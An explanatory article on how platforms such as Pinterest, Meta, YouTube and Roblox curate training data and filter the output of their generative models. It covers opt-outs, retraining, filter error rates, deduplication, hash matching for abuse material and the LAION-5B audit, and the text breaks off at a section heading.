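# Data curation and safety filtering for generative models on platforms for user-created content

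## How do platforms for user-made content use generative models, and what can go wrong?

A user-content platform is an online service whose users make and post its main content. Examples include YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Pinterest and Roblox, where people build games for one another to play. In the last few years, all of them have added generative models, which learn from examples to produce new text, images, video, sound or 3D objects. A user types a sentence, gets back a picture, a clip or a motorbike for a game, and can usually share it moments later.

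The companies' rules forbid some of what these models can make. To keep it out, the companies use both data curation and filters. Data curation means choosing, removing, labelling, rewriting or weighting training examples before a model learns from them. A filter uses a safety classifier, a model that scores content for breach of a stated policy, and blocks or removes anything that scores above a threshold. The content may be a training example, a user's prompt or the generative model's output. Every filter of this kind lets through some forbidden material and blocks some material that the rules allow.

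### Four uses

Most people encounter generative models on these platforms through creation tools. In May 2026, YouTube (2026) announced that Google's Gemini Omni model would power remixing in Shorts, its short-video format, letting users restyle another person's video with a prompt or add themselves to the scene beside its creator. The trade journalist Hutchinson reported that TikTok lets brands generate video with the latest Seedance model (*TikTok updates its AI video ad tools*, 2026) and lets livestreamers generate introductions of themselves (*TikTok Live adds AI-generated intros*, 2026). Roblox has offered text-to-3D generation since March 2025, first to game developers, who type the name of a prop and get its shape within seconds. Developers can also make the tool available to their players.

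Pinterest prefers to alter existing pictures rather than generate new ones, because its users are looking for real products they might buy (Wang, Yang and colleagues, *Pinterest Canvas*, 2026). Its Canvas system puts a new background behind an advertised product or extends a picture to fill a taller frame. In live comparisons with unenhanced images, engagement rose by 18.0% for the new backgrounds and 12.5% for the extended pictures. Engagement measures viewers' interest, but the owner of a picture may not welcome the change. In *From Tinder and Reddit to Amazon, unwanted AI images* (2026), Foley reported complaints from users about photos that services had generated or edited without their consent.

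Some platforms let users talk to a model through chatbots and game characters. Snapchat has included a chatbot, My AI, since 2023. In September 2026, Meta announced Muse, a personal AI agent that people can name, give an avatar and set to communicate as they like, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to Fortnite in May 2025. A language model generated his lines, and players soon got him to swear.

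Finally, platforms use generative models to help moderate users' content. YouTube is testing comment moderation that adapts to the preferences of creators who opt in, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *YouTube unveils AI creator tools, shopping features at annual event*. Roblox's text filters handled an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day in early 2025. These filters only classify messages, but Roblox uses language models to write artificial training examples for them when a type of violation is too rare to provide enough real ones.

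### Where users' content meets a model

A post can be used to train a generative model, given to one as input, or generated by one. A protection that works in one of these cases may do nothing in another.

A post used as training data is one of a great many examples, so it changes the model's behaviour very slightly. Pinterest draws heavily on pictures from its own service to train Canvas. A post used as an input has a far stronger effect on a single result, because the model works directly from it. In July 2026, Meta launched an image generator called Muse Image. The tool made the photos on every public Instagram account available as references for new images, unless the owner opted out. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members to change their settings, and Lindsay (2026), in *Meta Removes Muse AI Instagram Feature After Backlash*, reports that the talent agency CAA also objected. Meta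 withdrew the feature on 10 July, less than a week after the launch, saying that it had "missed the mark" (AsiaOne, *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool*, 2026).

That episode did not depend on what was in the model's training set. A model can draw an actor's face from a photograph that someone supplies, even if it was never trained on pictures of that actor. Removing a person's pictures from the training set therefore does not protect that person from this kind of use.

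Platforms differ most from stand-alone generators in how their outputs spread. A stand-alone generator returns a picture only to the person who requested it, who must then post it elsewhere for others to see. On a platform, that person can share it by pressing a button. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) advertises sharing "directly to your chat, story, or feed". The company that generates the picture therefore also supplies its audience, which may well include friends and classmates of the person shown. It may well have supplied the original photograph too. X encountered the risks of this arrangement at full scale when it let users edit other people's photographs with its chatbot Grok.

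Immediate publication also leaves little time for checking. Roblox can block a text message within milliseconds, before anyone reads it. It cannot hold back live speech in the same way. Its voice classifier takes up to 15 seconds to act, and by then the other players have heard the remark. However, a platform has controls that a stand-alone generator lacks. It can let someone make a picture privately but refuse to publish it, act on the account's history, take reports from viewers, and remove a post along with its copies. Any outputs it does publish join the pool of posts that the next training set may come from.

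### How the models learn

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a stretch of text. A program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including kinds that no platform wants. Roblox's Cube model generates 3D objects in the same way, representing shapes as tokens and predicting one token after another until the object is complete.

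Many image models, including Canvas, are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. The training program adds random noise to a captioned picture and has the model predict how to get back towards the clean version. It repeats this with both light and heavy noise, over millions or billions of pictures. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time, using the user's prompt in place of the caption.

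The model's text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that guide image generation. Descriptions with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers, so "dog" and "puppy" have nearly the same effect on the image. This is convenient for users, but it makes a subject hard to block by banning a word.

Image models commonly amplify the prompt's pull as well. Wang and colleagues dropped the text from 10% of Canvas's training examples, so that the model learned to work both with a prompt and without one. At each step of generation, the standard method makes both predictions and combines them:

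guided prediction = prediction without text + *s* × (prediction with text − prediction without text)

When *s* is 1, this is just the ordinary prediction for the prompt. A larger *s* exaggerates whatever difference the words make.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen dataset. It costs much less than training a new model because the model keeps most of what it has learned. Fine-tuning on examples of good replies turns a language model that only continues text into a chatbot. Pinterest trains one base model and then fine-tunes a separate variant for each job because the jobs conflict. Changing the background must leave the product exactly as it was, while setting the product into a room may mean turning it to a new angle. Wang and colleagues find the narrow variants much easier to control because they can limit each variant's training examples to edits with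 the properties they want. However, anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can also fine-tune it on material that its makers removed from the training data.

### One request from start to finish

With YouTube's remix tool, for example, a user taps Remix on an eligible Short, then writes a prompt, picks a suggested one or uploads up to three photos, and can rework up to ten seconds of the video, according to PPC Land's *YouTube brings Gemini Omni and personal avatars to Shorts at Google I/O* (2026). Suppose the uploaded photo shows a classmate who knows nothing about it, and the user wants to put the classmate in an embarrassing scene. A platform could place a safeguard at each of eight steps, the first three long before the user arrives.

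1. Data. The company collects examples. It can compare files with a list of digital fingerprints of known illegal material (hash matching), drop whatever a safety classifier flags, and leave out the posts of users who have opted out.
2. Training. The base model learns from what remains. Here the company can make some examples count more than others, which is called reweighting, to correct a lopsided dataset.
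3. Fine-tuning. Engineers adapt the model to its task. They can keep that task narrow, or train the model on examples of what it should decline to make.
4. Prompt check. The request arrives, and a guardrail model, a safety classifier that works while the generative model is in use, scores the words and the uploaded photo. Roblox has released one for others to use. In this case the words may be innocent and the photo certainly is.
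5. Generation. The model makes the clip. The platform can steer it away from certain content as it works, or deploy a model from which engineers have tried to remove the ability to make that content.
6. Output check. A classifier scores the finished clip before the user gets it. It has to cover sound as well as pictures, since the remix tool also generates new audio.
7. Publication. YouTube attaches a digital watermark, identifying metadata and a link to the original video, and creators can opt their Shorts out of visual remixing altogether. Instagram has a gate at this point for one of its tools: users can describe a visual effect and have it built, but only approved effects become available to the public, as Hutchinson reported in *Instagram launches visual effects creator for Edits* (2026). A platform can also let a video stand and withhold the money. YouTube does so for AI personas that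 pose as human doctors or lawyers, among other things, according to Stout (2026), in *Made on YouTube 2026*.
8. Report and removal. Viewers or the person in the clip complain, and the platform takes it down. YouTube's likeness detection helps people to find videos in which AI appears to have altered or generated their face, after which they can request removal through its privacy process.

Most of these safeguards do little for the classmate. Cleaner training data does not help, because the user supplied the face with the request. An output classifier may not flag a scene that is humiliating but not sexual or violent, and no classifier can tell from the image alone whether the person agreed. Likeness detection would suit this case well, but YouTube offers it only to people aged 18 and over. The remaining options are a complaint after the fact or an earlier decision about the product itself,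 such as Meta's withdrawal of its Instagram feature.

When a Roblox user successfully appeals a moderation decision, the company adds the example to the dataset that trains its classifiers. It also takes examples from abuse reports.

### Unsafe output and biased output

Each item of unsafe output breaks a rule on its own. Unsafe output includes sexual, violent and hateful material that the platform's policy forbids, material that is illegal everywhere or nearly everywhere the platform operates, above all child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and abuse of a real person. The most serious common form of such abuse is the non-consensual intimate image, a real or generated sexual or nude image of someone, made or shared without that person's consent. A reviewer can judge most unsafe output by looking at it, but abuse of a real person is harder to judge because the same picture may be a joke between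 friends or harassment.

Bias is a property of many outputs taken together, including whom the model depicts, in what roles and poses, and whom it leaves out. If a user asks for a hundred pictures of a doctor and 95 of them show men, a classifier that scores one image at a time will pass all hundred, because each is acceptable on its own. For the same reason, blocking individual images does not fix the bias. The only way to notice the pattern is to generate many images from the same prompt and count.

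Fixing one of the two problems can make the other worse. If a safety classifier flags women's bodies more readily than men's, a company that uses it to clean training data will also remove women from the data.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

Four measures describe how well a filter works, and all come from the same counts. In an invented example, a filter checks 10,000 images, of which 100 are truly unsafe.

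| | Filter blocks | Filter allows | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsafe | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of truly unsafe items that the filter catches: 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it wrongly catches, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of caught items that are truly unsafe. That is 90 out of 288, about 31%, so more than two of every three blocked images were fine. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

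F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In this case F1 is about 0.46. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low, and a filter cannot get a good F1 by blocking everything. But F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not match what a platform wants. Roblox trains its systems to err towards removal, and accepts that this frustrates users whose posts complied with the rules. Raising the threshold instead makes the filter block less, so recall falls or stays the same, while precision usually rises.

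Precision and F1 also depend heavily on how common unsafe material is. On a test set of 10,000 images, half of them unsafe, the same filter with the same 90% recall and 2% false positive rate would block 4,500 unsafe images and 100 acceptable ones. Its precision would rise to 98% and its F1 to 0.94, though the filter is unchanged. High precision or F1 on a balanced test set is therefore a poor predictor of the same score on a live service, where violations are rare.

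Roblox detected violations in as little as 0.01% of the chats, audio and images it covered from February to December 2024. At that rate, 6.1 billion daily messages would contain about 610,000 violations. A filter with a 1% false positive rate would block about 61 million acceptable messages a day, or about 100 for every real violation. Roblox reports a 1% false positive rate for its voice classifier and a recall 92% higher than the first version's. If that is a relative gain, the first version caught at most 52% of violations, and the current one could still miss many.

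All of these numbers depend on knowing which items are truly unsafe. Roblox tests this by having several people label the same examples. If they agree less than 80% of the time, the company takes it as a sign that the policy or the labellers' training may be confusing, and revises it.

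## How do users' posts become training data, and can users withdraw them?

Pinterest has described the training data for its Canvas image model in more detail than Meta or Roblox have described theirs. The basic unit of this data is the Pin, a picture that someone has uploaded or saved to the site, usually with a description. Pinterest trains Canvas on public Pins unless the user switches this off in the privacy settings.

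A Pinterest privacy policy that took effect on 30 April 2025 allows training on users' posts by default, "regardless of when Pins were posted", according to PetaPixel's *Pinterest to Train AI Models on User Content* (2025). The company told Futurism, for *Riding the Wave*, that the clause only described its existing practice. Pinterest says the earliest data was collected in 2009, so the data can include pictures that people saved long before image generators were useful.

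### From 17 billion pairs to 2.6 billion

Wang and colleagues started with more than 17 billion image-text pairs. They filtered these for image quality, text quality and how well the two matched, and kept more than 2.6 billion, or about 15%. They then used vision-language models, which generate text from images, to write new captions of varying lengths. Users' own descriptions are often poor training data because they don't describe the image, such as "need this for the patio!!" on a picture of a chair. The new captions are more useful, but any systematic errors in them carry over to Canvas.

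Canvas also needed before-and-after examples to learn editing. About 22% of the editing data came from a graph that links related Pins and the boards where users collect them. The engineers took one Pin as the starting picture and a neighbouring Pin as the target, and had a vision-language model write the instruction that would turn the first into the second. They dropped pairs that were too alike or too different. Another dataset began with pictures of rooms in which users had tagged the products. Pinterest therefore trains on some of its users' sorting and labelling as well as on their pictures.

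Wang and colleagues write that controlling the training themselves lets them "ensure safety, compliance, quality, and relevance", but they name no safety classifier, list no categories of forbidden content and give no threshold. In their appendices, they explain how they built each editing dataset, including the removal of copyright-restricted pictures from one. They also reproduce the questions they asked human reviewers, which concern visible defects and whether a picture suits the tool. They report no test for bias.

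Pinterest adds that it processed the data to meet its "trust, safety, and other internal standards". It also puts the training set for Canvas Version 5 at about 500 million rows, far below the figure of 2.6 billion pairs. The two figures may describe different versions of the model or count different things, but Pinterest does not explain the difference. These disclosures don't give outsiders enough information to calculate the contamination rate, which is the share of training examples that a safety classifier would label unsafe.

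### Why deleting a post is not enough

When a user deletes a post, the company can leave it out of the next training set, but deleting it does not change a model already trained on it. Each training example adjusts the same weights, building on the changes made by earlier examples, so no particular weight holds the deleted post for an engineer to find and erase. Datenschutz Hamburg, the city's data protection authority, told users in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that current technology cannot remove the influence of their data from a trained model, so an objection affects only future training.

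Wang and colleagues at Pinterest regularly retrain Canvas from scratch on data that reflects the latest privacy settings and opt-outs, because they consider this "the only way to guarantee" that a withdrawn picture has no influence on the model. Fine-tuning the existing model on a cleaner dataset would not guarantee this, since it starts from weights trained on the old data. For the same reason, the company also has to rebuild Canvas's specialised variants.

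This leaves a gap between training runs. A user who opts out just after the company has fixed the dataset for one run must wait for the next:

longest wait = time between dataset updates + time to train and launch the new model

If Pinterest updated the dataset every six months and took two months to train and launch a model, a user who withdrew a post could wait up to eight months for a model trained without it. These numbers are invented, because the authors say only that retraining is regular. Until the new model launches, the old one stays in use, and users see pictures made with Canvas about 90 million times a day. Retraining does not remove pictures the old model has already made.

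Retraining from scratch also has to cover everything that feeds into the model. The background tool includes a component that converts images to and from the compressed form Canvas works on. Engineers had adapted this component using Pinterest data, and Wang and colleagues do not say whether they retrain it after opt-outs. Pinterest also reports "continuous use of synthetic data", meaning computer-generated data. If an earlier version of Canvas generated any of that data, traces of withdrawn pictures could survive in it. Pinterest also trains on Pins that people saved as well as those they uploaded, so a photographer who opts out may still have work in the dataset through someone else's account.

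### Meta, X and Roblox

Meta trains its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts and on people's interactions with its AI features, and it adds new data continuously. In its description of its training data, Meta says it removes duplicates and some identifying details, but it does not promise to retrain its models from scratch when people object.

Meta had to negotiate with Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its privacy regulator for the whole EU, before it could train AI on Europeans' posts. According to the *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), Meta announced its plan to the regulator in March 2024 and paused it that June after the regulator raised concerns. It began training on 27 May 2025, using only adults' public posts. By then it had agreed to notify users, give them more time, simplify the objection form and filter both the training data and the outputs. People could also keep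 their posts out by making them private.

The regulator's statement came out of the kind of work described in the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a voluntary process in which companies discuss products before launch. This process is separate from formal inquiries, and the statement was not a ruling that the training was lawful. A complaint against Meta's approach was still open in Ireland in November 2026, according to Digi.no's *Meta trener KI på brukernes innlegg og bilder* (2026).

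Objecting takes about a minute, and Meta says it accepts every objection, with or without a reason. But the form covers only what the objector posts. Tobias Judin of Norway's data protection authority told Digi.no that a person's data can still enter the training data through other people's posts, even if that person deletes their account. He considers it almost impossible to be sure that one's data is left out.

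Meta does not offer the objection form to Americans. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, made her American account appear to be in London and found the option, but Meta's site then displayed a notice that the form was available only in certain regions. Cole also covered a dispute over new terms that would have let Meta train on content from websites connected to business accounts. After protests, Meta postponed the terms from 30 October to 20 November and deleted the word "train", but the remaining wording still allowed it to use the content to develop advertising and business products. Norwegian news organisations took Meta to court over the terms, and a district court barred it from applying them until a final judgment on their legality.

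The most recent conflict at X concerns information about third parties, who may never have posted there. X's AI agent, Grok Bot, gathered the information, and X trained models on it. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* reported that X had suspended this training at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The suspension does not cover public posts in general. On 4 December, the DPC announced in *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that it was in talks with several technology companies about agents and the training connected with them.

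Roblox attributes the 3D data used to train its Cube model to "the nature of our platform." Its announcement does not identify whose objects it used or how their creators agreed. Roblox has published a version of Cube for anyone to download, which makes Pinterest's remedy unavailable. The company could train a new Cube without a creator's work, but it could not make people delete the copies they already have. The same is true of any model whose weights Meta releases.

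### Consent before training, or objection afterwards?

Under an opt-in system, a company may train only on posts from people who have agreed, while an opt-out system lets it train on everyone's posts except those of people who have refused. Both can be legal in the EU because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not always require consent. A company can instead rely on a "legitimate interest".

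The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) list three conditions for relying on legitimate interest. The company must pursue a legitimate interest, need the personal data to achieve it, and show that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. The guidelines, a version for public consultation, cover data collected from outside websites, but the same legal test applies to a platform that relies on legitimate interest to use its own users' posts.

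Meta maintains that it meets the test and that a chance to object is enough. It says it needs public posts to make its models "contextually aware" and to match what people expect of them. Pinterest points to the licence that users grant it and to the ease of opting out. A practical argument for relying on opt-outs is that most people ignore most notices, so an opt-in dataset would be much smaller and would overrepresent people who tend to agree to things.

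Critics see the same inattention as a reason for companies to ask users first. Island.is' *Meta starts training its artificial intelligence*, a notice on the Icelandic government's website, warned that Meta would treat silence as approval. Malta's regulator, the IDPC, raised two further objections in *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training*. People had shared their posts to socialise, and training a model may not be compatible with that purpose. The law also limits companies to the data they need, which is hard to reconcile with taking all public content, however sensitive or irrelevant. Judin's rule of thumb is that AI training on personal data requires consent, though an opt-out can be enough if the data are less sensitive or the purpose is important.

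If a company never retrains its model, a user who misses the deadline to object can never withdraw their posts from it, which is a strong argument for asking users to opt in first. The argument is weaker if the company retrains regularly, because a late objection then leaves the posts in use for months rather than permanently. Retraining still doesn't address the objection that users' posts are being used for a different purpose than the one they were shared for. Opt-in doesn't fully solve the consent problem either, because only the person who posted a photo agrees, and several other people may be in it.

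EU law may become more favourable to companies. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) describes an EU proposal that would let organisations develop and run AI systems on personal data without first obtaining consent. In a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Ireland's financial sector, 64% opposed the proposal.

### When a model reproduces a training picture

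A model sometimes reproduces a training picture almost whole, which researchers call memorisation. This matters for privacy law as well as copyright. Kennedys' *Training AI models* explains that the European Data Protection Board, in an opinion the Irish regulator requested, said authorities must judge case by case whether a trained model is anonymous. A company therefore cannot assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous.

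In 2022, while preparing its image generator DALL·E 2, OpenAI tested how often an earlier model reproduced images from the training data. Its researchers took 50,000 captions from the data, had the model generate a picture for each, and compared the results with the original images. They found a few hundred true copies, a rate below 1%. Almost all were simple graphics, and every one had near-duplicates in the training set, so the model had in effect been trained on the same picture many times. For instance, a drawing of a clock showing one o'clock might appear again with the hands at two and at three.

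The researchers fixed this by keeping one picture from each group of near-duplicates. Comparing every image with every other would have taken a great deal of computation, because the dataset held hundreds of millions. They instead sorted the images into clusters of similar pictures and searched for duplicates only within each cluster. With 1,024 clusters of equal size, this cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of about a thousand. The method misses any pair split between two clusters, and in a test on part of the data it found 85% of duplicate pairs.

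Clustering different random samples of the data produces different boundaries, so a pair separated in one clustering may be together in another. With five clusterings, the search found 97% of duplicate pairs in a test subset. If the misses had been independent, five rounds that each found 85% of the pairs would have missed fewer than one in 10,000, so some pairs must be consistently hard to catch.

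Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the dataset. The researchers worried that this would harm the model, since it might have learned to tell the time from the clocks. They trained one model on the full data and another on the deduplicated data, and human judges slightly preferred the second. When they repeated the test with the 50,000 captions, they found no reproduced images, even after comparing each output with the whole training set.

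That is a strong result for ordinary use, but it does not rule out copying. If the captions were a random sample, zero copies in 50,000 attempts is statistically compatible with a rate of up to about six in 100,000. At six in 100,000, a service making a million pictures a day would produce 60 copies daily.

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues took the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in the training data of Stable Diffusion, a later public image generator, and generated 500 images from each picture's caption. They recovered about a hundred near-copies. They also trained models on a small research dataset with and without its duplicates. When they removed the duplicates, the number of pictures they could extract fell from 1,280 to 986, a much smaller improvement than at OpenAI.

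Developers still routinely remove duplicates from training data. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, hosts MONET, an open image collection that its makers advertise as filtered and deduplicated. Removing duplicates matters more on a platform where people repost what they like, because the most popular pictures have the most copies. Wang and colleagues say they removed duplicates from some of Canvas's editing datasets, but they don't mention doing so for the main set of 2.6 billion pairs, and they report no test for memorisation.

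Reposting also undermines withdrawal. If a user opts out but forty other people have saved the same picture, a model retrained from scratch could still learn it from their copies, perhaps well enough to reproduce it. A similarity search like the one OpenAI used to find duplicates could also find these copies for removal along with the original. Wang and colleagues do not describe doing this for opt-outs.

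## How is unsafe material found and removed before training?

No company can have people look at every picture in a training set of hundreds of millions, so developers train a safety classifier to do most of the checking. Pinterest does not name any such classifier for Canvas. In 2022, OpenAI explained how it built its classifiers for filtering DALL·E 2's training data. Its engineers wrote a policy, labelled some examples, trained a classifier, looked for its mistakes, set a threshold and ran the classifier on the whole dataset. Careful developers then audit the images that remain after filtering.

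### Training a classifier from a few hundred examples

To filter out graphic violence and sexual content, OpenAI first wrote a specification of each category. If a specification doesn't mention cases such as marble nudes or photographs of surgery, each labeller has to guess how to label them, and the classifier learns from those guesses.

The engineers then gathered a few hundred examples of what did and did not belong in each category. A classifier trained on so few examples makes many mistakes. To improve it, OpenAI used active learning, which means using the current classifier to choose the images that people label next. Labelling random images would have been slower, because if one image in a hundred is unsafe, a labeller has to look at about 99 acceptable images for each unsafe one.

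The engineers set the classifier's threshold low enough to flag nearly every unsafe image, along with many acceptable ones. People labelled the flagged images, and the engineers trained the next version of the classifier on the corrections to reduce false positives. Most of the flagged images were harmless, so this also limited the labellers' exposure to unsafe ones. But the method could not find unsafe images that the classifier had scored too low to flag.

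To find those misses, OpenAI started with unsafe images that people had already labelled. A classifier usually gets its own training examples right, so the engineers trained hundreds of versions, each without some of the labelled images, and tested each version on the images it had not seen. If these versions often classified an unsafe image as safe, that suggested the classifier would miss similar images too. The engineers searched the unlabelled collection for such images, and people labelled what they found. With enough computers, the active learning step took minutes.

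Suppose the classifier tends to miss violence in black-and-white photographs. A search starting from a single labelled example could find hundreds of similar pictures, and the next version of the classifier would learn from them. If the labelled set contained no such photograph, the search would have no example to start from.

### Why most of the removed images are acceptable

OpenAI set its final thresholds to favour recall over precision, reasoning that it is much easier to teach a model something new later, by fine-tuning it on more data, than to make it forget what it has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and OpenAI acknowledged that most of those images did not break its policy.

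A filter can lose that much acceptable material even when its error rates look respectable. Assume a dataset of 100 million images, of which 1.2% are unsafe, and a classifier with 98% recall and a 4% false positive rate:

| | Filter removes | Filter keeps | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsafe | 1,176,000 | 24,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Acceptable | 3,952,000 | 94,848,000 | 98,800,000 |
| Total | 5,128,000 | 94,872,000 | 100,000,000 |

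The filter misses 24,000 unsafe images and removes about 3.95 million acceptable ones. Its precision is only about 23% (1,176,000 ÷ 5,128,000) because unsafe images are rare. OpenAI's account doesn't include its filter's recall or false positive rate, but the rates assumed here would also remove about 5% of the data.

Raising recall from 98% to 99% would halve the number of unsafe images left in the training data. Cutting the false positive rate from 4% to 1% would keep nearly three million more acceptable images and raise precision to 54%. Filters also mistakenly remove some kinds of acceptable images more often than others, which can skew whom the model depicts.

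A developer has more time to filter a dataset than to check a prompt while the user waits. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, therefore suggests using a small guardrail model in production and a slower, stronger one to clean the data. The stronger model matters particularly to platforms, because a platform's moderation classifier has already passed many of the posts that are still online, and running the same classifier again will mostly repeat its earlier mistakes.

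### MONET: three classifiers, any of which can reject

A more recent example is MONET, an open image collection on Hugging Face. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) started with 2.9 billion image-text pairs, mostly from LAION and COYO, two large collections of web links. They first removed small, unattractive and duplicate images, which left 121.1 million for the safety filters.

They then kept only the LAION images that also appeared in a version of the collection that LAION had vetted for safety, which removed 1.29 million images. Next they ran three classifiers for sexual content, one of their own and two public ones, and removed any image that at least one flagged. This removed another 1.19 million and left 118.6 million. Later filters for duplicates, watermarks and stock-photo sites reduced the published collection to 103.8 million.

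Rejecting an image when any one classifier flags it helps because different classifiers miss different unsafe images. For example, if three classifiers each catch 80% of unsafe images and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.8% of unsafe images (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), so recall rises to 99.2%. If each also wrongly flags 1% of acceptable images, the combined false positive rate rises to about 3%. Real classifiers miss some of the same images, so the actual gain in recall is smaller.

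Requiring all the classifiers to agree has the opposite effect. With the three imaginary classifiers, it would cut recall to 51% but almost eliminate false positives. That makes it suitable for collecting examples of unsafe images, where missing half of them is acceptable, but not for cleaning a training set. *SafeVision* (2025) used a similar method to collect accurately labeled examples of unsafe images for training a guardrail model. The researchers sorted a LAION collection with one classifier and kept an image only if four vision-language models all confirmed its category.

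Aubin and colleagues set the threshold for their own classifier by hand and used the recommended one for a detector from the dating company Bumble. They found that many images scoring just above the Bumble detector's threshold were only mildly unsafe or were safe, typically nude sculptures and paintings. The other public detector, Falcon, gives only a yes or no, and many of the images it rejected were not clearly unsafe. MONET includes the Bumble score for every image, so a developer who wants a stricter filter can lower the threshold without running the detector again.

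Safety filtering removed 2.1% of MONET's pool and 5% of OpenAI's. The difference is weak evidence of which filters were more accurate, because OpenAI also removed violent content and the two pools differed before filtering.

### Auditing what is left

Aubin and colleagues checked the remaining images using a model that turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, with similar numbers for similar pictures. They took a small set of unsafe "seed" images, looked up the 100 nearest neighbours in the filtered pool, inspected those neighbours by hand, and found nothing harmful.

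This audit is a sensible way to look for remaining unsafe images of a known kind. A clean result suggests that few images resembling the seeds remain, but it is much weaker evidence about other unsafe material. A search that starts from sexual images will not find a beating or a hateful symbol, and it may miss unusual sexual images that differ from all the seeds. The audit also cannot estimate how many unsafe images remain, because the inspected images are not a random sample.

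A random sample of the remaining images can be used to estimate what share is unsafe, but the sample has to be large. In the worked example, about one in 4,000 of the remaining images is unsafe. A reviewer who looked at 1,000 of them would have only a 22% chance of seeing an unsafe one, and would need to look at about 12,000 for a 95% chance.

Developers can also have another classifier score the filtered data, which costs less than human review, but the result then depends on that classifier's accuracy. *No Safe Dose* (2026) points out that "0%" unsafe images means only that the classifier used to build the dataset found none. Aubin and colleagues accept that no filter catches everything and advise anyone who deploys a model trained on MONET to check its outputs as well.

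### Matching known files

Developers can also use hash matching to find CSAM. Child protection organisations supply lists of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of files their staff have already identified as abuse material, so a developer can remove matching files without viewing them.

A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, matches only an exact copy of a file. Changing one pixel or saving the picture again produces an entirely different hash. Perceptual hashing gives similar-looking pictures similar hashes, so it can also catch altered copies. Microsoft's PhotoDNA uses perceptual hashing to find CSAM.

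Aubin and colleagues used a simpler perceptual hash, pHash, to find duplicates in MONET. The program shrinks the picture to 32 by 32 grey pixels and separates its broad patterns of light and dark from the fine detail. It keeps 64 numbers that describe the broad patterns and records each as 1 or 0, depending on whether it lies above the median. To compare two pictures, the program counts how many of the 64 digits differ. Resizing a picture changes few of them, but cropping or mirroring it can change many. pHash also gave nearly the same 64 digits to several unrelated products photographed on white backgrounds, including a shoe and a memory card.

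Neither kind of hash can identify new abuse material. Someone has to find a picture, confirm what it shows and add its hash to a list before any filter can match it.

Hash matching still finds large amounts of suspected child sexual abuse material. In 2025, Amazon reported hundreds of thousands of suspected items that it had found in data gathered for AI training and removed before using the data, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon told reporters that it found the items through hash matching, and that about 99.97% of its reports resulted from scanning "non-proprietary training data", as quoted in Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. None of the 380,000 reports that Stanford CIS counted for the first half of the year involved AI-generated images. NewsX noted that Amazon says it tends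 to over-report, so the total is not a count of confirmed files. Child safety officials complained that Amazon had not said where the material came from, which makes it harder for the police to find perpetrators and protect victims.

### LAION-5B

The best-documented failure to filter out CSAM involved LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. LAION, a German non-profit, published 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with captions and an automatic score for how likely each image was to be unsafe. It did not distribute the images, so developers downloaded them from the links, some of which led to posts on social media platforms.

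LAION had tried to remove illegal material before the release, using a model that compared the images with keywords. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that some of the keywords made little sense, such as "underaged", a legal concept the model had not learned to recognise. Thiel argued that if LAION had worked with a child safety organisation, it could have removed every known abuse image while assembling the dataset.

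Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, tried to measure how much abuse material the filters had missed. His team did this without viewing the abuse images. They started with the links that LAION had scored as most likely to be unsafe and sent them to PhotoDNA, which fetched the images and compared them with known material. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can legally view such images, then checked the matches and removed errors.

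The team then searched LAION's embeddings for the nearest neighbours of the confirmed images, much as OpenAI had done with the images it missed. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates, which they also sent to PhotoDNA. They ran the candidates that matched nothing through a classifier from the child safety organisation Thorn, which can flag previously unknown material, and passed the highest-scoring links to the Canadian centre. Finally, they compared the exact fingerprints in LAION's files with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

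Thiel's team found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in the dataset, of which outside experts validated 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). The validated images were about one in six million links. In his report, Thiel called this a significant undercount because hash lists are incomplete and classifiers miss some material. He guessed that the true number could be two to five times what the team had found. About 30% of the links the team checked were already dead, though a developer who had downloaded the dataset earlier might still have the pictures. Thiel also warned that repeated copies of the same picture could strengthen a model's memory of particular victims, which is another reason to remove duplicates.

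### The cleaned release

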